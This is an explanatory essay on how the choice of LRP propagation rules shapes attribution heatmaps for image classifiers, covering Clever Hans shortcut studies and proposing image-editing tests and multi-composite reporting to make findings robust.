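The user discussed so far wanted to know the truth but had expectations about it. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider people who may prefer that others not learn the truth. They call a context cooperative if the provider and recipient of an explanation want the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, and adversarial if the two have conflicting interests, as when a bank has to explain to an applicant why it refused a loan.

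Bordt and colleagues tested methods such as LIME and SHAP on tabular data, but did not test LRP. In one example, they applied four methods to a single trained model's decision about one person. One method attributed a large share of the decision to the first of 12 features, while another attributed the most to the ninth. They also looked at explanations such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". For a common credit dataset and a standard model, each applicant had more than 100 of these.

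According to Bordt and colleagues, the provider in such a situation can pick the explanation that suits it from many plausible ones, without falsifying anything. An outside examiner can reject methods that fail basic checks, but cannot show that one of the remaining explanations is more correct than another.

The same is possible with LRP. For example, a loan model might be a single neuron without a bias. An applicant's income contributes 5 to the score, employment 3, and postal code −6, so the score is 2. The bank approves loans only for scores above 3.

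| Rule | Income | Employment | Postal code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | 3 | −6 | 2 |
| z-plus | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 |

Without the postal code, the score would have been 8 and the applicant would have received the loan. LRP-0 shows this, but a bank that wanted to avoid a discrimination complaint could use z-plus, which would give the applicant no sign that the postal code mattered. The relevances would still add up to the score, and the bank could cite many published papers that use the rule.

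Bordt and colleagues count medical software as a mostly cooperative setting, since a company that builds a system to detect skin cancer will work closely with the doctors who use it. That seems right during development, but if the company later shows the same heatmaps to a regulator or a buyer, it has an interest in heatmaps that center on the lesion and not on a ruler beside it. Researchers who hope to publish are somewhere in between, because they want to understand the network but also have a reason to prefer one result. Simmons and colleagues' explanation requires only that they have such a reason.

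### Dropping a rule because it is defective

Some rules should be changed. Copying β with the wrong sign or overlooking a skip connection is an error regardless of how the heatmap looks, and consistency is no reason to keep it.

Correcting such an error can make the evidence stronger. Suppose a composite produces heatmaps that center on the object 90% of the time, whether or not the network uses the object. These heatmaps look sensible, but their likelihood ratio is 1. If the user replaces this composite with the one from the first example, fewer heatmaps will look sensible, but the ratio will rise to 3.5. A user who drops z-plus in the upper layers because it ignores the class may likewise get fewer sensible heatmaps but stronger evidence.

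The objection fails if the user looks for defects in a rule only when its heatmap looks odd. Almost every rule has some known drawback, so a user who dislikes a heatmap can almost always find a good reason to change the rule. Each reason may be true, but if the user never checks for the same drawbacks when a heatmap shows the dog, the effect is the same as trying composites until a heatmap shows the dog.

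It helps to ask whether the user would have rejected the rule for the same reason even if the heatmap had looked sensible. An arithmetic error passes this test because it affects every photograph. Rejecting a rule as too noisy for one picture passes only if the user has a standard for noise and also discards noisy heatmaps that highlight the dog.

### Tuning for a clearer picture

Users may also say that they tune heatmaps to make them readable, not to reach a conclusion, and the difference matters. Suppose half of all composites give a clear heatmap and half give a blurred one, regardless of what the heatmap highlights. The user tries composites until one is clear and accepts it whether it shows the dog or the lawn. The clear heatmap then centers on the dog with a probability of 0.7 or 0.2, the same as in a single attempt, so the ratio is still 3.5 however many composites the user tries.

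Choosing rules for clarity preserves a heatmap's value as evidence only if clarity is unrelated to where the relevance falls, and in photographs the two are often related. A dog has a recognizable outline, while relevance spread over grass can look like noise. Suppose 80% of heatmaps that center on the dog seem clear, but only 20% of those that center on the lawn do. A user who tries independent composites until one seems clear will then end up with a heatmap centered on the dog 90% of the time if the network uses the dog, and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.8, even though the user chose only for clarity.

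Zheng and colleagues argue that rules such as z-plus partly reconstruct the image, so the most readable heatmap may show the dog's outline simply because the outline is in the photograph. Changing only how the relevances are displayed is safer. Stronger colors or a larger image can help readers without moving relevance from the lawn to the dog, as long as the user makes the same changes to every heatmap.

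### Tuning on cases with a known answer

Tuning can also be a form of calibration. Engineers can reasonably adjust a thermometer until it shows the right temperature in ice water and boiling water, because they then use it elsewhere without changing it. A user could likewise tune a composite on networks whose behavior is known, then apply it unchanged to new ones.

Testing a composite on networks whose behavior is known is probably the best defense of tuning, because it can supply the numbers that were assumed in the first example. Suppose a user has 100 networks known to rely on the object and 100 known to rely on the background, and a fixed composite produces heatmaps centered on the object for 70 of the first group and 20 of the second. For similar networks, a heatmap centered on the object then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favor of reliance on the object. Trying many composites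 on these networks does no harm if the user estimates the ratio on other networks that were not used for tuning.

The known cases must include networks that rely on the background. If they all rely on the object, a composite that always highlights the object may score best, and nothing in the data would reveal this. Ordinary photographs are a poor substitute for known cases, because users usually only assume that the network relies on the object in them. A composite calibrated on one type of network may also behave differently on another, as z-plus did when Gibaru and Nyiri moved from VGG-16 to ConvNeXt-Tiny.

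The user also has to keep the composite fixed when a new heatmap looks odd, which can be hard. An example in the American Scientist article shows why this matters. Nosek, Spies and Motyl had found that people with extreme political views tended to see shades of gray as closer to black or white. The effect was large and statistically significant, and they calculated a 99% chance that it would reach significance again in a new sample. When they reran the study with the procedure fixed in advance, the effect disappeared (p = 0.59). In *False-Positive Citations* (2018), a look back at their 2011 paper, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn particularly emphasize fixing analyses in advance.

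### Heatmaps that only suggest what to test

Some users look at heatmaps only to get ideas about what the network might be using, which they then test in another way. Gelman and Loken, for all their criticism, see nothing wrong with researchers revising a hypothesis after looking at the data. If a heatmap highlights the lawn, the user can cover the lawn and see whether the output changes, so a wrong heatmap wastes only a little time.

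Trying many composites can help here, but only if the user keeps the odd heatmaps. In the example with 100 photographs, the fixed composite gives 40 heatmaps that highlight the background. Checking all 40 finds 16 of the 20 real cases, along with 24 false alarms. A user who has tuned the odd heatmaps away has only two left to check and misses the other 18 cases. Tuning toward the object is therefore especially harmful in exploratory work, where the surprising heatmaps are the useful ones.

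This defense also depends on someone doing the test. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, researchers studying game-playing networks often make heatmaps for a few situations and interpret the strategy by eye. The paper cites Atrey and colleagues, who found in 2020 that only 7% of interpretability claims had been verified by experiment. Without the test, readers may mistake a heatmap meant as a suggestion for an established finding, and a heatmap from a tuned composite is poor support for a finding.

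## How can a finding be made to depend less on the choice of rules?

The most secure LRP findings are those that no longer need the heatmap. Once a heatmap suggests what a classifier relies on, the user can change that part of the image and see what happens to the output, which does not depend on the propagation rule.

### The photographer's tag

The best-known case is the classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a Fisher vector model with a neural network on PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector model is an older type that summarizes many local image features in one long vector and applies a linear classifier to it. The two models found horses about equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%.

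The Fisher vector model and the neural network needed different rules. For the Fisher vector model, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-0 in the linear classifier, LRP-epsilon for the step that builds the vector, and the flat rule to spread each local feature's relevance over its patch of pixels. For the neural network, they used alpha2-beta1 in every layer. On some horse pictures, the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a small source tag, while the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. When they looked more closely at the data, they found such tags in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

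The heatmaps alone would have been weak evidence of a difference between the models, because the rules differed too. Using alpha2-beta1 in every layer also tends to highlight the same things whatever the class, so it might have highlighted the horse even if the network had relied on the tag. Editing the pictures avoids this problem. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer recognized the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse.

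These edits are shown on example images and no averages are given, so we know that the tag can decide the output, but not how often it does. In unedited photographs, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses when the tag was present than when it was absent, while the network did about equally well with or without it. However, the tagged photographs came from the same website and may have had other things in common.

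### Blue bands around airplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search many heatmaps at once. It shrinks the heatmaps for a class to a coarse grid and groups similar ones. SpRAy found four groups in the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps: two with the tag, one with horses and riders, and one with the wooden hurdles used in show jumping.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by eye. In one group of airplane pictures, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. Around an airplane, this usually produces plain blue bands.

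They tested this by making the images square in other ways, such as cropping them, mirroring their content at the edges, or adding bands of random noise, random color or sky blue. For airplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average score for "airplane", and noise lowered it most. Sky-blue bands lowered the score much less than bands of random color did, and on pictures without airplanes, sky-blue bands raised it. A general disturbance of the network could explain why noise lowered the score, but it is unlikely to raise the score for the one class that the heatmaps pointed to.

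The heatmaps behind this finding came from applying the alpha2-beta1 rule in every layer, which is a poor choice for many purposes. The heatmaps were good enough to suggest what to test, and the test doesn't depend on the rule.

### When the test does not confirm the heatmap

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) looked for similar shortcuts in VGG-16 on ImageNet. They used a composite with LRP-epsilon near the output, LRP-gamma in the middle and z-B near the input. They also extended SpRAy with a score that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps fall into separate groups. They found candidate shortcuts that included a jigsaw pattern on pictures of puzzles, Chinese characters on pictures of cartons, and a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks.

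Anders and colleagues then pasted each candidate onto all the validation images for 100 classes. The jigsaw pattern made accuracy collapse. When they retrained the network with the pattern on pictures of other classes too, accuracy on the altered images recovered to about 50%. The garbage-truck watermark had little effect on accuracy despite its high relevance in the heatmaps, a result they call somewhat surprising.

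Accuracy may be too coarse a measure to show the watermark's effect. If the watermark raises the logit for "garbage truck" from 2 to 6 in a picture of a cat, and the logit for "cat" is 12, the network still classifies the picture as a cat. The watermark may also matter only when the picture contains something that looks like a truck, or the heatmaps may have exaggerated its importance. Removing the watermark from truck pictures and measuring the logit for "garbage truck" would test the heatmaps' finding more directly.

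Some cues are hard to paste because they look different in every picture. For these, Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations for images with the cue from those for images without it. The classifier gave them a direction in activation space, which they added to the activations for other images. One of their networks classified skin lesions, and in its training data colored band-aids appeared only next to one benign type of lesion. Adding the band-aid direction at a convolutional layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11 and raised that of the benign class from 0.51 to 0.94.

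These effects are large, but they don't prove that the direction represents band-aids. Anders and colleagues checked this by looking at whether LRP heatmaps of the linear classifier highlighted the band-aids, so the interpretation again depends partly on propagation rules. In a similar experiment with faces, a direction meant to represent shirt collars seemed to include uncovered ears as well. Editing pixels instead lets anyone see what changed.

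### Removing a shortcut from the network

If a network really relies on a shortcut, correcting the network should improve its performance on images where the shortcut misleads it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares five correction methods, three of which use explanations, when data is scarce and the shortcut almost always accompanies the class, even in the validation images.

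The methods that use explanations generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds images to the training data, each altered just enough to flip the network's decision. One of the study's two authors also helped develop this method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The results are less informative about LRP heatmaps. Unlike the most consistent method, the other four need labels that identify which images contain the shortcut. The study tested these four once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with data in which very few images lacked the usual combination of shortcut and class.

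### Why an edited image carries more weight

A user who edits an image can compare the network's outputs before and after the edit. The result doesn't depend on which composite the user prefers, and it is the same for any other network that computes the same function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly distinguishes attribution, which divides up a prediction, from the causal effect of changing a feature. It describes confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes decisions.

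As in perturbation tests, the output may change only because the edited image is unlike the training data. To check for this, the user can try different replacements, as in the airplane test, and make an edit of the same size elsewhere in the picture. The user can also add the cue to pictures of other classes. If the score for the suspected class then rises, the change is harder to explain by the image being unlike the training data.

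Adding the cue also helps when a picture contains several cues that are each sufficient. If either the tag or the horse is enough for the network to output "horse", removing the tag doesn't change the output, even though the network would rely on the tag in another picture. An edit that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that has an effect.

Editing the pictures takes work because someone has to find the cue in each one and replace it convincingly. This is easy for a tag in a corner but hard for something like the lighting.

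### Practices for the heatmaps themselves

If a claim has to rest partly on heatmaps, the user can choose the composite on separate images and write it down before making heatmaps of the images in the study. This keeps those heatmaps from influencing the choice, but they may be noisier than they would have been with another composite. If the user later finds a real defect, they can correct it, rerun every image and report both versions. The separate images need to include enough exceptions, such as horses without a tag. The reproducibility study found that tuning correction methods was unreliable with too few such images, and the same problem could affect the choice of a composite.

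A paper also has to describe its method exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item reporting checklist. It groups the assumptions into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference point, the path from that point to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule. For LRP, most of the composite falls under the conservation rule. LRP can also involve a reference point, as in the pixel limits of the z-B rule, and a user who averages heatmaps over altered copies of an image has to describe the alterations.

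An adequate description for VGG-16 might read like this:

- **Network:** batch normalization merged into the preceding convolutions.
- **Rules:** LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.1 in the fully connected layers, LRP-gamma with γ = 0.25 in the convolutions, and z-B in the first layer, with its pixel limits. Biases count as inputs.
- **Output:** the logit of the predicted class.
- **Display:** relevances added over the three color channels, with one color scale for all figures.
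- **Software:** Zennit, with its version number.

Reporting the rules and display settings takes only a few lines, and leaving out some of these details can mislead readers. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for instance, write alpha2-beta1 with β = −1, so a reader needs their formula as well as the numbers. The display can matter just as much. In one experiment, Anders and colleagues kept the relevances of the color channels separate because color was the evidence the network could use, and adding the channels up could have hidden it.

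Showing the result under several defensible composites lets readers see how much it depends on the rules. Steegen and colleagues proposed the same idea for psychology in 2016. They called it multiverse analysis, and it involves running all the reasonable versions of an analysis and reporting every result. Repeating LRP with different composites takes little computation, but the paper gets longer and the researchers have to justify their list of composites. They should choose the list in advance, because otherwise they could drop the composites that disagree. The list should also include composites that differ substantially, because ten values of γ that give nearly the same heatmap test the result little more than one value does.

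Checking whether the particular claim holds under each composite is more useful than requiring the heatmaps to agree in every detail. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

Computing a heatmap for a second class, usually the runner-up, shows whether a highlighted area is related to the class in question. This takes only one more backward pass per image, and both heatmaps need the same color scale.

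The most demanding practice is to test the composite on a network whose training data contains a deliberately added shortcut. Anders and colleagues colored 20% of the training images of one handwritten digit, trained a network on the resulting dataset, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. They then colored every validation image to measure how much each network relied on color. For five digits, accuracy fell below 30%, and SpRAy clearly separated the heatmaps of colored and white digits. But the network trained with colored 8s often mistook other colored digits for an 8, and SpRAy did not reveal this. A search through heatmaps can therefore miss a shortcut the network has learned.

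Such a test requires training extra networks, and a planted color may be easier to detect than a natural cue. But high accuracy doesn't justify skipping the test. In the Lorenz-63 study, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the network's attributions could differ most from the values calculated from the physical equations where its forecasts were best.

### A hypothetical claim under four composites

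Suppose a researcher suspects that VGG-16 uses sand in the background as evidence for "camel". The numbers in this example are invented. The researcher selects 200 new photographs of camels on sand, outlines the sand, and chooses "llama" as the second class. Before making any heatmaps, the researcher also writes down the claim that, on average, the sand has positive relevance for "camel" and makes up a larger share of the total relevance for "camel" than for "llama".

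Three of the composites are Zennit's EpsilonPlus, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat and EpsilonGammaBox. The fourth is the three-part recipe (LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, LRP-epsilon in the upper convolutions and LRP-gamma in the lower ones) with z-B in the first layer. Applying four composites to two classes and 200 photographs requires 1,600 heatmaps. At the speeds Samek and colleagues report, a graphics processor can compute them in well under a minute. The table shows the sand's share of the total relevance in two possible outcomes.

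| Composite | Outcome 1, "camel" | Outcome 1, "llama" | Outcome 2, "camel" | Outcome 2, "llama" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EpsilonPlus | 24% | 9% | 24% | 23% |
| EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 17% | 2% | −4% | −3% |
| EpsilonGammaBox | 21% | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Three-part recipe | 19% | −1% | −6% | 8% |

The first outcome supports the claim. Under every composite, the sand counts as evidence for "camel", and its share is clearly larger than for "llama". The amount varies between composites, but the claim doesn't depend on it. If the researcher wanted to report an amount, they would need to give a range, from 17% to 24%.

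In the second outcome, the sand has positive relevance for "camel" under two composites and negative relevance under the other two. Even the two positive results don't connect the sand with camels in particular, since its share is about the same or higher for "llama". The heatmaps therefore don't support the claim, although the network may still use the sand. A researcher who had made only the EpsilonPlus heatmaps for "camel" would have found a share of 24% in both outcomes and could not have told them apart.

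Agreement would not be conclusive either, because all four composites use LRP-0 or LRP-epsilon in the fully connected layers and could share an error that arises there. The researcher could therefore replace the sand with grass, gravel and snow in turn and measure how far the logit for "camel" falls relative to the logit for "llama". As controls, the researcher could replace an equally large area of sky and place llamas on sand. If all three replacements reduce the lead of "camel" by more than the change of sky does, and sand raises the logit for "camel" relative to "llama" in the llama images, the claim no longer depends on any of the four composites. If the edits have no such effect, the researcher should doubt the claim even though the heatmaps agree.
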